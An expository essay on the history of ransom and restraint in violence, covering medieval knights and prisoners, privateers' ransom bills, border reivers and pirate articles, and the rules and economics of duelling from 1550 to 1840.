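Knights in this same small world also punished cruelty. In the early eleventh century, Geoffrey of Thouars cut off the hands of Hugh of Lusignan's knights. Hugh retaliated only by refusing to accept ransom for his prisoners from Geoffrey's side, which must have cost him money too. During a war over the inheritance of Breteuil in Normandy, Reginald de Grancy killed a garrison that had surrendered to him, and Orderic wrote that this more than anything made everybody hate him. The men of Geoffrey, count of Mortagne, were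 trying to capture a baron named Gilbert de Laigle when one of them accidentally killed him with a thrown lance. Fearing a long feud, the count made peace with Gilbert's nephew and gave him his daughter Juliana in marriage.

A besieged garrison could ask for time to seek help from its lord and, if none came, surrender without disgrace. In 1100 Count Helias of Maine was besieging a Norman garrison in the citadel of Le Mans. The two sides threatened each other daily but also joked and played tricks, and Helias often visited the defenders unharmed, wearing a white tunic as a sign of truce. After King William Rufus died, neither of his brothers could send help, and they allowed the garrison to surrender. Helias gained a fortress he had been unable to storm, and he let the men leave with their horses, arms and possessions.

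Gillingham adds that knights learned to capture each other in the tournaments of northern France. These were mock battles between large groups, in which knights tried to take opponents alive and ransom them. Young English nobles had to cross the Channel for this training because England banned tournaments until the 1190s.

### Longer wars and unprotected people

The prospect of ransom could draw men into a war. From 1083 to 1085 William the Conqueror's forces besieged Sainte-Suzanne, a castle that Hubert, viscount of Maine, held against him. They built a siege castle nearby but made no progress. The constant skirmishing attracted experienced knights from Aquitaine, Burgundy and elsewhere, who came to serve Hubert, hoping for plunder and captives. They often captured wealthy Norman and English lords, and Orderic says that Hubert and his supporters made "an honourable fortune" from the ransoms.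 Strickland concludes that ransom could reduce killing while also escalating a war. Captured lords were more likely to survive, but their ransoms helped pay for more fighting.

The local people had to feed these armies or see their crops burned. Knights ransomed peasants too, which is why the oath of Beauvais made them promise not to. But nobody treated a peasant as an honourable opponent. He had no castle to surrender, few friends who could retaliate, and no reputation that would get him released on parole.

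The Anglo-Normans were also far less merciful in Wales and Ireland than in France. Gerald of Wales, a churchman of mixed Norman and Welsh descent, wrote in the late 1180s that the French "ransom their captives, we massacre them". The Normans regarded the Welsh and Irish as barbarians and mutilated, killed or enslaved their prisoners. They also hired Welsh archers and spearmen for other wars, even though these men had a reputation for taking no prisoners.

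Both self-interest and prejudice could explain this. Wales and Ireland had few castles and little coin, so a captive was worth less, and a Norman who spared a Welshman could not count on being spared in return. Some evidence suggests that money alone was not enough. Anglo-Saxon England had plenty of coin and had paid enormous sums to buy off the Vikings, but English lords did not generally ransom the warriors they defeated. Vikings did ransom some important Christians for large sums, so a shared faith was not necessary.

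Ransom could become routine only if both sides expected surrender to be safe. During the Viking siege of Paris in 886–887, twelve Franks laid down their arms, expecting to buy their freedom, and the Vikings killed them. Warriors who see this have good reason to fight to the death, which makes capturing them more dangerous. Both sides can therefore keep killing each other even when both could profit from ransom. Strickland finds that customs in Wales changed as castles spread. By the late twelfth century, Welsh leaders were allowing each other's garrisons to leave with their horses and arms, though the wars with the English remained savage for another hundred years.

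### When killing was worth more

The convention of sparing knights broke down in England at Evesham in 1265. Royal forces killed about 25 high-born knights and mutilated the body of the rebel leader, Simon de Montfort. The chronicler Robert of Gloucester called it murder, not battle. His shock shows that people still believed in the convention, but in Gillingham's account later battles on English soil followed the pattern of Evesham.

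At Courtrai on 11 July 1302, militias from the Flemish towns, fighting mostly on foot, defeated an army of French knights. They killed its commander, Robert of Artois, and hundreds of other nobles. The Flemish leaders had reportedly forbidden their men to take prisoners. Men who stopped to secure a captive would have left gaps in the infantry line, exposing it to cavalry. The townsmen were also commoners in rebellion against the French king, so they had little reason to expect that French knights would spare them in return, as they would fellow knights.

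Before Crécy in 1346, English commanders similarly decided to take no prisoners for ransom. Strickland also blames the mass use of archers for the enormous losses among the French nobility at Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt. An archer shooting from a distance cannot accept a surrender or easily claim a prisoner afterwards.

At Agincourt on 25 October 1415, Henry V feared a new French attack and ordered his men to kill the many prisoners they had already taken. Chroniclers report that the captors refused because they did not want to lose their ransoms, and that Henry gave the task to an esquire with two hundred archers. He seems to have exempted the most important captives. If the reports are right, Agincourt closely resembles the second row of the table. The captors wanted their money even at a dangerous moment, while the king was thinking about the whole army, so greed may have protected the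 prisoners longer than his sense of chivalry did.

Henry also imprisoned a few lower-ranking men from the same campaign, who were still in prison when he died. The review *Ambühl, Prisoners of War* (2014) reports that Rémy Ambühl, a historian of ransom in the Hundred Years War, believes Henry was punishing these men for insulting him by refusing to surrender. Contemporaries were puzzled that he bothered with such unimportant prisoners.

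According to Strickland, rivals for the throne in the Wars of the Roses, the English civil wars of the later fifteenth century, reversed the old pattern by trying to spare common men but executing the nobles they captured. Common soldiers were the winner's future subjects. A captured nobleman could raise another army if he lived, and the winner could confiscate a traitor's estates, which were usually worth much more than a ransom. The nobles on both sides were still Christians, and many were related. Their religion and ideals had changed much less than the value of keeping an opponent alive, so the reversal is strong evidence that self-interest had supported the earlier restraint.

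### Ransom reaches the common soldier

Ambühl's research shows that by the fifteenth century ransom was no longer a privilege of knights. *Ransoming prisoners of war became widespread in the Hundred Years War* (2013), an article about his work, quotes him as finding "widespread evidence" that captors increasingly ransomed commoners. He drew on court records, receipts, petitions and other documents. Two sergeants-at-arms in English service claimed that repeated capture had ruined them, John More after seven captures and Jean de Rousselet after fourteen. Both men must have been freed quickly enough to return to war and be captured again.

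Soldiers of all ranks, down to the lowest archer, held prisoners for ransom. They set the price according to the prisoner's rank, office, wealth and connections, and added the cost of keeping him. Merchants lent money and moved it across the Channel, which made it easier to collect from people with little cash. These services could make it profitable to spare a man whom his captor might earlier have thought worth nothing. This behaviour fits self-interest well. Honour could also have spread down the ranks, since common soldiers served beside knights and copied them, but it would not explain why captors adjusted the price so carefully.

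Common soldiers remained less safe than nobles, and victors massacred lower-ranking prisoners up to the end of the Hundred Years War. Ambühl names six things that bound and protected a prisoner: the law of arms, royal ordinances, honour, contract law, fear of retaliation, and money. Several of these gave a poor soldier less protection, and a prince who wanted revenge could override them all.

In the abstract of his thesis, *Prisoners of War in the Hundred Years War*, Ambühl argues that this system grew "from below", as captors and prisoners made their own arrangements because no official structure existed. Governments took it over later, as they gained control of their armies. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, opposing commanders increasingly agreed to exchange prisoners of equal worth, with fixed ransoms for each rank. In 1678 France and the Dutch Republic agreed at Nijmegen to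 free all their prisoners without ransom. Through such clauses, governments gave up their soldiers' claims to ransom without compensating them. By then rulers valued prisoners mainly because holding them deprived the enemy of soldiers.

### Mercy, prowess and the people in between

Gillingham believes that historians have been too cynical about chivalry. He concedes that ordinary soldiers gained little, perhaps nothing, from the new conventions. He thinks women and children benefited most, because slave-raiding in Britain and Ireland ended in the same period. In earlier wars raiders had killed the men, and often the old and the sick, so that they could carry off people who could work. During a Scottish invasion of England in 1138, some raiders took pity on their captives and gave them to a church in Carlisle. A papal legate, Alberic, then persuaded the Scots to free the other women and children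 and to promise to kill only those who fought them.

The captives could not pay for their freedom, and the Scots who released them gave up valuable property, so their release is better evidence of conviction than anything in the ransom trade. Gillingham acknowledges that economic change probably helped in the long run, because a growing population made other kinds of labour more attractive than slaves. Violence against women continued, and soldiers still seized them to extort money from their husbands and fathers.

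The historian Richard Kaeuper stresses the violence that chivalry encouraged. Knights admired prowess, meaning skill and courage in fighting, above everything else, and they regarded violence as a privilege of their rank. In Kaeuper's view, knights often lived up to their ideals, and the trouble came mainly from the ideals themselves, which gave men a reason to fight. Medieval writers praised chivalry as the cure for disorder even though knights were causing much of it.

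Chrétien de Troyes's twelfth-century poem *Perceval* contains evidence for both views. The young hero meets knights in a forest and takes them for angels. His mother tells him that they are "the angels who cause people such grief" and that they kill whoever they come across. Later the man who trains Perceval tells him to show mercy to any knight he has beaten who can no longer defend himself, but does not extend this instruction to the other victims his mother described.

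The two sides partly measure different things. Strickland and Gillingham show that a knight who lost a battle in the twelfth century was much more likely to survive than a nobleman who lost one in the tenth. Kaeuper asks whether a society with such knights was more peaceful. Nobody can count all the deaths, but at Sainte-Suzanne, safer combat for knights probably meant a longer war for everyone else.

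Self-interest explains most of the pattern, but not all of it. At the battle of Lincoln in 1217, a royal army defeated English rebels and their French allies. The royalist commander Fawkes de Bréauté ordered his crossbowmen to shoot only the horses, an order that the hope of ransoms could explain. But the royalists then held back from the pursuit to let friends and relatives on the other side escape. Every knight who escaped was a ransom lost, so greed cannot explain their restraint, but affection for their own kind can. After the battle, the same army plundered the town, including its churches.

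## Rules among raiders, pirates and privateers, 1500 to 1856

By the end of the seventeenth century, rulers had largely taken over the ransoming of soldiers, but ransom at sea remained a private business for another hundred years. Privateers were private warships licensed to capture enemy merchant ships. Investors fitted them out and shared the proceeds with the crews. Governments relied on privateers because their own navies were too small to fight a war at sea alone. In 1708, Britain gave up its share of the captured ships, known as prizes, to attract more privateers.

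Privateers could legally take an enemy merchant's ship and everything in it, but because doing so was expensive, many sold the ship back to its captain on the spot, sometimes for half its value.

### What a capture cost

Merchant ships carried guns, and some crews used them. In 1744 the crew of a French merchant ship killed eighteen men on a privateer from St Kitts in the Caribbean. Even if the privateer won, the fight could ruin the cargo or sink the prize.

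The captors then had to take the ship to a prize court, which decided whether it really belonged to the enemy and could be sold. The voyage took time and exposed them to capture. They could stay at sea by sending the prize home with some of their own men, called a prize crew, but Leeson and Nowrasteh report that fewer than a third of American prize crews reached port in the War of 1812. Sending men away also weakened the privateer. The British privateer Sheerness had so few men left that it let five possible French prizes escape. Captors also had to feed their prisoners, who might revolt. During the American Revolutionary War, British prisoners overpowered two prize crews from the American privateer Yankee and then captured the Yankee itself. If a prize did arrive safely, import duties could take 30 to 40 per cent of its value.

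Leeson and Nowrasteh (2010) use an invented example in *Efficient Plunder*, an earlier version of their article, to show how such costs make a bargain possible. Two men live on opposite sides of an island, and each can catch 20 fish a day. The stronger man wins nine fights in ten, and every fight destroys two fish. In the time the stronger man takes to cross the island to rob his neighbour, he could catch five fish. The weaker man walks faster and would lose only two by crossing.

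If the stronger man attacks, he gains an average of 0.9 × (20 − 2 − 5) − 0.1 × 5, or 11.2 fish. The weaker man keeps 18 fish one time in ten, an average of 1.8. Suppose instead that the weaker man catches 18 fish and brings the stronger man 12 without a fight.

| | Raid | Bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger man's gain | 11.2 fish | 12 fish |
| What the weaker man keeps | 1.8 fish | 6 fish |
| Fish lost to both | 7 | 2 |

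Both men do better from the bargain than from a raid, but the weaker man would still rather keep everything, and he has a reason to cheat. The stronger man will not cross the island for fewer than about 7.6 fish, so the weaker man could leave 7.5 at home and bring only 10.5. The stronger man would then get less than he expects from a raid, and if he foresees this he will refuse the deal. The weaker man can solve this problem by handing over a hostage, something worth at least 1.5 fish to him and nothing to anyone else. He gets it back when he has delivered all the fish he promised. The stronger man gives a similar pledge so that he cannot demand extra for returning the hostage.

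### The ransom bill

On 7 October 1711 the Ambuscade, a privateer from Bristol, captured the French ship St Nicolas with 9,000 fish, forty hogsheads of salt and four of oil. The two captains, Robert Summers and Jacques Ayreau, signed a contract called a ransom bill the same day. Ayreau promised to pay 11,500 French livres in London, which the bill put at about £950. In return he could sail on to Nantes or another French port, if he arrived within seventy days. Two Frenchmen, Joachim Bruneteau and André Caillaud, agreed to go to England as hostages until the money came. Ayreau also owed three shillings and fourpence a day for their food, or £10 for two months.

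The St Nicolas was thus free to sail on its captain's promise to pay. The ransom bill also served as a pass. Other British privateers who saw it would normally let the ship go. They had little to gain by seizing it, because British prize courts would not award them a ship that another British privateer had already ransomed.

Nathaniel Fanning, who served on the French privateer Comte de Guichen during the American Revolutionary War, wrote that he and his crew released two British ships for a ransom of 3,200 guineas and a smaller vessel for 500. He reckoned this was no more than half of what they were worth, but thought it wiser than risking the voyage to France. If the ransom was exactly half their value, sending the ships in would have paid better only if they had a better than even chance of arriving, and duties would have meant they needed a higher chance still.

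Fanning's bargain depended on the British owners paying after their ships were safe. Both hostages and the courts gave them reason to pay. An enemy privateer could not normally sue in a British court, but a British captain held for ransom could. In 1696 John Munden of the Reyner promised a French captain £170 and gave himself up as a prisoner. The Reyner's owners got their ship back but never paid. Munden sued them from prison in St Malo and won, so the French captain got his money and Munden went free. The court papers date from 1698, so Munden may have been held for two years.

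### When bargaining worked

The first of Leeson and Nowrasteh's three conditions is that bargaining must be easy. Captains who spoke different languages could find it difficult, so French privateers in the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714) carried ready-made contracts in their enemies' languages. Both captains also knew roughly what the ship and cargo would sell for, so they had less to haggle over.

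A more ambitious bargain, in which merchants would have agreed not to arm their ships at all, was too difficult to arrange. Suppose that guns costing $100 would save a merchant $150 worth of goods, for a gain of $50. If a privateer promised to take $60 less than he could from an unarmed ship, the merchant would be $10 better off without the guns, and the privateer would get $90 more than if the ship were armed. But the merchant would have had to make this deal before sailing, with every privateer he might meet, so he bought the guns.

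The two sides also had to agree about who was stronger. Between 1739 and 1748 the average privateer was a ship of 166 tons with 35 guns and 100 men, while its average victim was a ship of 241 tons with 28 guns and 111 men. Most merchant captains therefore assumed that any privateer attacking them would win, and they surrendered. Mistakes led to bloody battles, as in January 1813, when the crews of two merchantmen off St Vincent thought that together they could beat the American privateer Dolphin and surrendered only after heavy bloodshed.

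The remaining condition was that ransom agreements could be enforced. Most captures ended without a ransom, but the share ransomed varied by port and by war. French privateers ransomed 2,118 ships in the War of the Spanish Succession, nearly 30 per cent of their captures. Between 1702 and 1712, privateers from Dunkirk and Calais ransomed nearly 56 per cent of the British and Dutch ships they seized. Between 1776 and 1783, enemy privateers ransomed 507 of the 3,386 British merchantmen they took, or about 15 per cent.

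Captors also stopped ransoming ships when it no longer benefited them. In March 1815 Captain Matthews of the Baltimore privateer Ultor learned from a passing ship that the war was over. He was going home anyway, so ransoming a ship would no longer save him a voyage, and he took the prizes he met on the way home in the usual manner. His choice fits self-interest much better than a settled objection to seizing whole ships.

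### Bonds and prisoners

Ransom gave privateers little reason to treat poor sailors well, since the money was mostly in the ship and cargo. Governments gave them a separate reason by requiring a performance bond, which the owners could lose if the crew mistreated prisoners, seized neutral ships or sailed outside the area or period of the licence. In Britain guarantors backed the bond, and the sum depended on the size of the ship or crew. George II's instructions of 1739 forbade privateers to kill, maim or torture captives in cold blood.

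Prize courts made such rules harder to evade. They wanted testimony from two or three of the captured sailors, usually the captain and some officers, so a crew that had beaten its prisoners risked having them testify about it. In an 1805 case, the British judge Sir William Scott refused to award the ship Anna to the privateer Minerva because the Minerva's crew had earlier abandoned the prisoners from a Spanish vessel on an uninhabited island near the mouth of the Mississippi. The court punished the Minerva for mistreating men who had nothing to offer in return for better treatment.

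Governments had their own reasons to want privateers to show restraint. They traded prisoners man for man with the enemy, so a captive who died in a privateer's hold left them one fewer to exchange. They also wanted to avoid quarrels with neutral countries. In the St Nicolas contract, Ayreau declared that Summers's men had not treated his crew barbarously or stolen from the cargo since the agreement. Summers probably wanted that statement to show to the officials who could call in his owners' bond.

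### Border raiders and pirate crews

Families on both sides of the border between England and Scotland raided each other throughout the sixteenth century, a practice they called reiving. Leeson (2009) argues in *The Laws of Lawlessness* that they kept the raiding from turning into chaos with the Leges Marchiarum, a cross-border criminal law that the border people developed themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *March law (Anglo Scottish border)*, plaintiffs and defendants met on "days of truce" at an agreed place on the border, with jurors from both countries. The usual fine, according to the local-history site reivers.info, was "double and sawfey". Gentlemen valued the stolen goods, and the raider owed three times that amount, partly to repay the victim for the trouble of finding him. At that rate, raiding was profitable only if the chance of having to pay the fine was below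 one in three.

Border law was often broken. In 1575 a truce day at the Redeswire, a pass in the Cheviot Hills, ended in a battle, and the Scots carried off the English warden, Sir John Forster, who himself had a reputation for corruption. Wardens were royal officers in charge of the border districts, so the law was less purely home-grown than Leeson suggests. Clan Irving's *Border Reivers* describes an especially violent outbreak of raiding after Elizabeth I died in 1603, when borderers believed that the law lapsed until a new monarch was proclaimed. If borderers had enforced the rules entirely by themselves, a queen's death should have made little difference. Her successor, James, already king of Scotland, abolished border law soon afterwards.

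Pirates had no government to enforce their rules. Leeson and Coyne argue in *Conflict-Inhibiting Norms* that criminals need rules more than honest people do, because they cannot go to court and have already shown they are willing to steal. An average pirate crew in the early eighteenth-century Caribbean had about eighty men, and a brawl near the gunpowder could kill them all. Crews therefore wrote down articles of agreement. Bartholomew Roberts's articles, which survive in a history of piracy from the 1720s, gave every man a vote on important matters and an equal claim to fresh food and liquor. They banned gambling for money and required lights out at eight. The crew marooned any man who cheated the company of a dollar's worth of plunder. A man who robbed a shipmate had his nose and ears slit before the crew put him ashore. Men who quarrelled had to settle the matter on land with sword and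 pistol, supervised by the quartermaster, one of the ship's officers.

Border law and pirate articles protected different people. A border family might raid one month and lose its own cattle the next, so it had some use for a law that also protected its enemies. Pirates did not expect merchants to rob them, and Roberts's articles protected only his crew. Merchant sailors appear in them only as the source of plunder. Border law probably worked better for some victims than for others, since a man with armed relatives could bring a claim to a truce day more safely than a widow could.

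### More efficient plunder, and perhaps more of it

Ransom at sea saved lives and ships, but it was still robbery, and hostages might spend months in prison. Ransom may also have encouraged more plunder by making it cheaper, much as ransoms had drawn knights to the siege of Sainte-Suzanne. Leeson and Nowrasteh raise this objection themselves and compare the problem to Somali piracy, where each shipping firm has good reason to pay but the payments attract more pirates.

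They answer that the result depends on how many more privateers went to sea because of the extra profit, which the historical record does not settle. Ransom reduced the total damage if few did, but if many did, the additional attacks and the warships sent to stop them could have outweighed the savings. Even in the first case, they consider the overall gain small, because most captures did not end in ransom. Their evidence shows that captors and captives gained from a ransom once an attack had begun, but not that merchants as a whole were better off because privateers offered it.

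### Governments end the trade

A ransom could suit both captains and still annoy their governments. The captor's government wanted the enemy to lose ships, but a ransomed ship went back to trading, and the government collected no import duty from it. The victim's government saw money go to enemy raiders, and its navy lost the chance to retake the ship. The Royal Navy recaptured 495 British merchantmen from privateers between 1776 and 1783, slightly fewer than the number ransomed. These conflicts of interest probably explain much of the legislation that followed.

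In 1756 France forbade its privateers to ransom any ship until they had brought three prizes to port, and in 1782 it banned ransom contracts altogether, for both captors and victims. That same year Britain forbade its merchants to buy back their captured ships, and in 1793 it forbade its privateers to sell captured ships back to their owners. Despite these bans, British captains still offered ransom bills to American privateers in the War of 1812. The Americans accepted them because an unpaid creditor could have the ship seized in a foreign port. This threat did not work on Arctic whalers, because they never needed to visit a foreign port.

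On 16 April 1856, after the Crimean War, Britain, France, Russia, Austria, Prussia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the Declaration of Paris, a treaty that abolished privateering. It also protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, except for contraband, and required blockades to be effective. The preamble cites disputes and uncertainty in maritime law as problems and does not mention cruelty.

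In the 1856 Declaration of Paris, Britain gave up its old claim to seize enemy goods from neutral ships, but it benefited from the ban on privateering because it had the world's largest merchant fleet and so the most to lose from privateers. It also had the largest navy and could do without privateers of its own. Britain and France had issued no privateering licences during the Crimean War, which had just ended, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. A country with many merchant ships and few warships would give up more, so the declaration was partly a case of exclusion.

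The United States was such a country, and it refused to sign unless the powers also stopped their navies from seizing private property at sea. The declaration bound its members only towards one another, so the United States and other countries could still use privateers against each other. In 1861 the breakaway Confederacy began licensing privateers against Northern shipping, and Lincoln's government offered to sign. Britain and France would not let the signature affect the war already under way, and the Americans dropped the offer.

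## How duelling became a code, 1550 to 1840

A duel of honour was a fight between two gentlemen over an insult, arranged in advance and fought under agreed rules. The custom developed in several European countries in the sixteenth century, out of tournaments, feuds and the medieval practice of deciding lawsuits by combat. Duelling was illegal in most places, so duellists had no equivalent of the prize courts and bonds that held privateers to their bargains. Gentlemen wrote the rules themselves and punished offenders mainly by shunning them.

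Early duelling was very bloody. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023) repeats an estimate that perhaps ten thousand French gentlemen died in sword duels between 1591 and 1610.

### From group fights to a procedure

In 1660s London, gentlemen wore swords every day and often drew them as soon as a quarrel began. Each man might bring seconds, who at that time also fought. *The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002) describes a fight in which the Duke of Buckingham and two companions faced Lord Shrewsbury and two of his. All six were wounded, and two died. Contemporaries suspected a plot to murder Buckingham, so even they could find it hard to tell a duel from an ambush.

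By the late eighteenth century a quarrel between gentlemen in Britain or America usually went through these steps:

1. One man insulted another, typically by calling him a liar. Pulling his nose meant the same thing.
2. The insulted man chose a friend as his second, who asked the other side to withdraw the remark or explain it away.
3. If this failed, the second delivered a challenge.
4. The challenged man generally chose the weapons, and the seconds settled the distance, the signal and the number of shots.
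5. The two men met, often at dawn and outside the town, and the seconds tried once more to reconcile them.
6. They fired, and after one or two shots the seconds usually declared that both had satisfied their honour.

The delay gave the men time to calm down and sober up. Seconds could also make concessions that the duellists could not. Ahn and colleagues summarise the game theorist Barry O'Neill's argument that a man who offers to compromise may seem to lack honour, which makes compromise harder to reach. A second was not defending his own honour, so he could propose an apology without looking afraid.

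In 1798 the British prime minister, William Pitt, fought a duel with the politician George Tierney on Putney Heath over something Pitt had said in Parliament. Each man fired twice, and Pitt fired his second shot into the air. The seconds then insisted that the matter end there.

### The codes of 1777 and 1838

Delegates from five Irish counties agreed on a written code at Clonmel in 1777. It set out how a man could make amends for each kind of offence. A man who had called another a liar could beg his pardon, or exchange two shots and then apologise, or exchange three and then explain himself. Otherwise the two went on firing until one of them was badly hit. A blow was a worse offence, and a spoken apology was not enough. The offender could hand his victim a cane and let himself be beaten on the back with it. If they fought with swords instead, they continued until "one is well bloodied,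 disabled, or disarmed", or until the offender was bleeding and begged pardon.

Other Irish rules slowed the quarrel down. Seconds had to attempt a reconciliation before the meeting, and they could not deliver challenges at night unless the other man was about to leave. But the code also banned firing into the air as "children's play", a rule Pitt's second shot would have broken. The reasoning was that a man with no real complaint should not have sent a challenge, and a man in the wrong should have apologised before he arrived.

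John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of South Carolina, published an American code in 1838. He advised a man who had been insulted in public to "never resent it there" and to send a note through a friend later. The friend, known as a second, was to "soothe and tranquilize" him. Wilson blamed most duels on inexperienced seconds. His rules for the duel itself, however, gave each second a loaded pistol and allowed him to shoot an opponent who fired before the signal.

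Neither code protected everyone. A gentleman could ignore a challenge from a man of lower rank, and Wilson also let him ignore one from a man who had put up with a public disgrace. Working men in London settled quarrels with their fists, which gentlemen considered vulgar by the end of the century. Duellists' wives and children had no say in the procedure, though they could lose a husband or father and his income.

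### Swords, pistols and the risk of death

Shoemaker studied accounts of duels fought in and around London between 1660 and 1800. Corfield, in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*, reports that Shoemaker has identified 236 duels over the slightly longer period from 1660 to 1830. More than a fifth of the men in Shoemaker's sample who fought with swords died, and another quarter were wounded. The risk of death with pistols was about a third as high, roughly 7 per cent. Both death rates are probably too high, because duels in which nobody was hurt were less likely to leave a record.

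Evidence from elsewhere also favours the pistol, though the estimates vary a great deal.

| Duels | Weapon | Reported risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1660–1800 | Sword | More than 20% |
| London, 1660–1800 | Pistol | About 7% |
| Ireland, eighteenth century | Sword | 39.4% |
| Ireland, eighteenth century | Pistol | 5.6% |
| United States, one writer's estimate of 1836 | Mostly pistol | 1 in 14, or about 7% |
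| US senators who came under fire | Mostly pistol | 3 of 41, or about 7% |
| Germany | Pistol | About 20% |

The Irish, American and German figures come from Ahn and colleagues, who took the Irish ones from the historian James Kelly's data. Kelly's figures suggest that the change in weapons mattered even more in Ireland than in London.

Shoemaker attributes the lower death toll from pistols to duellists' restraint rather than to inaccurate weapons. Gunsmiths made duelling pistols more accurate throughout the late eighteenth century, and one officer who wrote on duelling reckoned that even a poor shot who took his time had a five to one chance of hitting his man. But duellists thought it dishonourable to exploit this accuracy. They avoided rifled barrels, which spin the bullet and make it fly straight, and discouraged sights. They also considered it bad form to practise beforehand or take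 careful aim. After Captain Edward Clark shot Captain Thomas Innes in Hyde Park, Innes complained that Clark had taken "full aim at him".

In some early pistol duels the men took turns firing, which gave each of them time to aim. Later writers preferred that both fire at a signal, such as a dropped handkerchief, because the men had to watch the signal instead of each other. In the first pistol duel that Shoemaker found in London, Richard Thornhill killed Sir Cholmley Deering from four yards away or less. By the second half of the eighteenth century the usual distance was about ten paces, or 25 to 30 feet. In 72 of the 78 duels for which Shoemaker knew the number of shots, the men fired only once or twice, whereas a sword duel normally lasted until somebody was hurt or disarmed.

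Fairness was another reason for the change. A trained swordsman would nearly always beat a man who wore a sword only for show, while anyone could quickly learn to fire a pistol. When Captain Richard Jasper challenged Joseph Brice in a coffeehouse, Brice said he did not wear a sword or know how to use one, so they fought with pistols.

Shoemaker attributes the milder rules to changing ideas about how a gentleman should behave. Polite society had come to expect men to control their anger and consider other people's feelings, but it still admired courage. Standing still while someone fired at him let a man show courage without showing rage. Sword fights may have been getting safer before pistols took over. Five of eighteen participants died in the first quarter of the eighteenth century, and four of twenty-two died later. These numbers are far too small to prove much, but they fit his view that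 attitudes changed before the weapons did.

### What duellists may have gained

Manners may explain why duels became gentler, but not why men who disliked bloodshed went on duelling. Several economists have looked for a benefit that would make the risk worthwhile.

In *The Duel* (1984), Schwartz, Baxter and Ryan asked whether duelling gentlemen could have been acting efficiently. Part of their argument, as Ahn and colleagues report it, is that libel law was weak. Courts were reluctant to accept truth as a defence, so a man called a thief could win damages without convincing anyone that he was honest. If gentlemen duelled because courts could not repair their reputations, most duels should have begun with attacks on a man's public standing, and the custom should have faded as legal remedies improved. Ahn and colleagues could easily infer the cause of 23 duels in the 1984 article, and 15 of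 these grew out of public conflicts such as political disputes.

London fits this account less well. Duelling was common there in the late eighteenth century, but gentlemen were also turning more often to the courts and newspapers. After Colonel Thomas McCarthy claimed to have seen Lieutenant Patrick Leeson working as a servant, the two men went through a court case, a duel, a brawl, at least two more court cases and a series of letters to *The Times*. The duel made the quarrel worse. A duel does not show who was telling the truth, and it can repair a reputation only in places where people treat courage as an answer to the accusation. After Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in 1804, he was ruined politically in the northern states but welcomed as a celebrity in Nashville.

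Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, offer a reason why courage might matter to other people. They assume that rulers and patrons gave offices to men they trusted, but could not directly observe how much a man had invested in the connections and good name that made him trustworthy. Allen and Reed call this investment social capital. A man with a lot of social capital would accept a challenge because he would lose so much if polite society shut him out, while a man with little to lose would decline. The duel thus worked as a screen, a test that sorts people by what they are willing to risk.

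This explains several odd features of duelling. The quarrel could be trivial, because the purpose of the duel was to test the men. Skill should not decide the result, since a good shot with no social capital would pass too easily. The test also had to be dangerous enough to put off outsiders without killing too many insiders. For the same reason, it made sense to exclude people who could never hold office.

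Ahn and colleagues found no duel in their American data that led to a patronage appointment. Men could hold office without having duelled, and duelling did not guarantee an office. These findings are weaker evidence against Allen and Reed's screening theory than they appear, because a screen can work by keeping out men who refuse, without promoting those who fight, and many officeholders may never have received a challenge. Allen and Reed were also writing mainly about European aristocrats, while many of the Americans had to win elections. Ahn and colleagues do not compare the careers of men who refused a challenge with those of similar men who accepted, which would be a better test.

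*The Deadliest of Games* (Kingston and Wright, 2010) argues that duellists fought to protect their access to credit. Southern planters owned land and enslaved people, which they could not sell quickly without heavy losses, and owed large debts that creditors could often call in at short notice. Their lenders judged them by their character. If one creditor heard that a planter was a liar and demanded his money, others might follow, as in a bank run. Kingston and Wright model this as a repeated game in which randomly paired players must sometimes fight to show that they deal honestly. They expect duelling to be common where lending is personal and to fade where banks examine accounts, as happened in the American North.

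Debts rarely appear as the stated cause of duels, however. Ahn and colleagues collected 130 newspaper reports from the early 1860s. Among those that gave a reason, about a third of the quarrels were political and only about 6 per cent were financial. Ahn and colleagues take this as evidence against the credit theory, but Kingston and Wright could answer that a political slander would frighten creditors as much as an unpaid bill. London's merchants and bankers are a more serious problem for the theory. They depended on their credit at least as much as any planter, yet Shoemaker found very few of them among the duellists, most of whom were noblemen, gentry or military officers.

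Kingston and Wright guess that a duellist had about an even chance of surviving, but few loans would be worth that risk. Their theory is considerably easier to believe if the risk of death was 7 per cent.

Ahn and colleagues prefer a fourth explanation, in which the threat of a duel discourages slander. In their model two rivals compete for public support, and each can slander the other. Let θ be a man's standing with the public, γ the damage that slander can do, and l the amount his rival spreads. The public then judges him as if his standing were

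θ − θγl / (1 + l).

A duel removes a share α of the damage. Suppose that θ is 10, γ is 0.5 and l is 1. The slander lowers his standing from 10 to 7.5, and a duel with an α of 80 per cent raises it to 9.5. He will challenge his rival if the improvement is worth the risk of death. His rival knows this and may slander him less.

The threat of a challenge works best when duels are moderately dangerous, because people don't fear a harmless duel and don't believe anyone will risk a very deadly one. This would explain why Southerners kept using old-fashioned pistols when better guns were available. But in the model, personal attacks only distort public debate. An editor who printed a true story about a corrupt senator could also expect a challenge, so fear of duels may have protected some gentlemen from exposure.

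### Refusing alone

All of these theories can hold even if men disliked duelling. British officers who refused a challenge were "sent to Coventry", meaning their fellow officers spoke to them only on duty. In the American South, a challenger could "post" a man who refused, publicly declaring him a coward. *Harper's Weekly* wrote in 1859 that in many states a politician who would not fight could not win votes. Under Wilson's code, a man who had accepted one public disgrace could no longer expect others to answer his challenges.

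In *The Deadliest of Games*, an earlier paper by Catilina and Wright, an officer's decision whether to duel depends on what he expects to lose by fighting, what he would lose from the shame of refusing, and what he gains by showing courage. Suppose that he values his life at 1,000 and that a pistol duel carries a 7 per cent risk of death. His expected loss from fighting is 70, but he gains 10 in his comrades' esteem, so his net loss is 60. If he is the only officer who refuses, he loses his friends, his credit and his chance of promotion, which are together worth 200 to him, so he will fight.

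Now suppose that he also thinks duelling is a sin and would give 50 to avoid it. Fighting then costs him 110, still much less than the 200 that refusing costs. He will refuse only if enough of his fellow officers do too, because contempt from people who have themselves refused means less. If the cost of refusing falls in proportion to the share who refuse, the choices are as follows.

| Fellow officers who refuse | Cost of refusing | Officer with no objection to duelling | Officer who thinks it a sin |
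|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Fights | Fights |
| 25% | 150 | Fights | Fights |
| 50% | 100 | Fights | Refuses |
| 75% | 50 | Refuses | Refuses |

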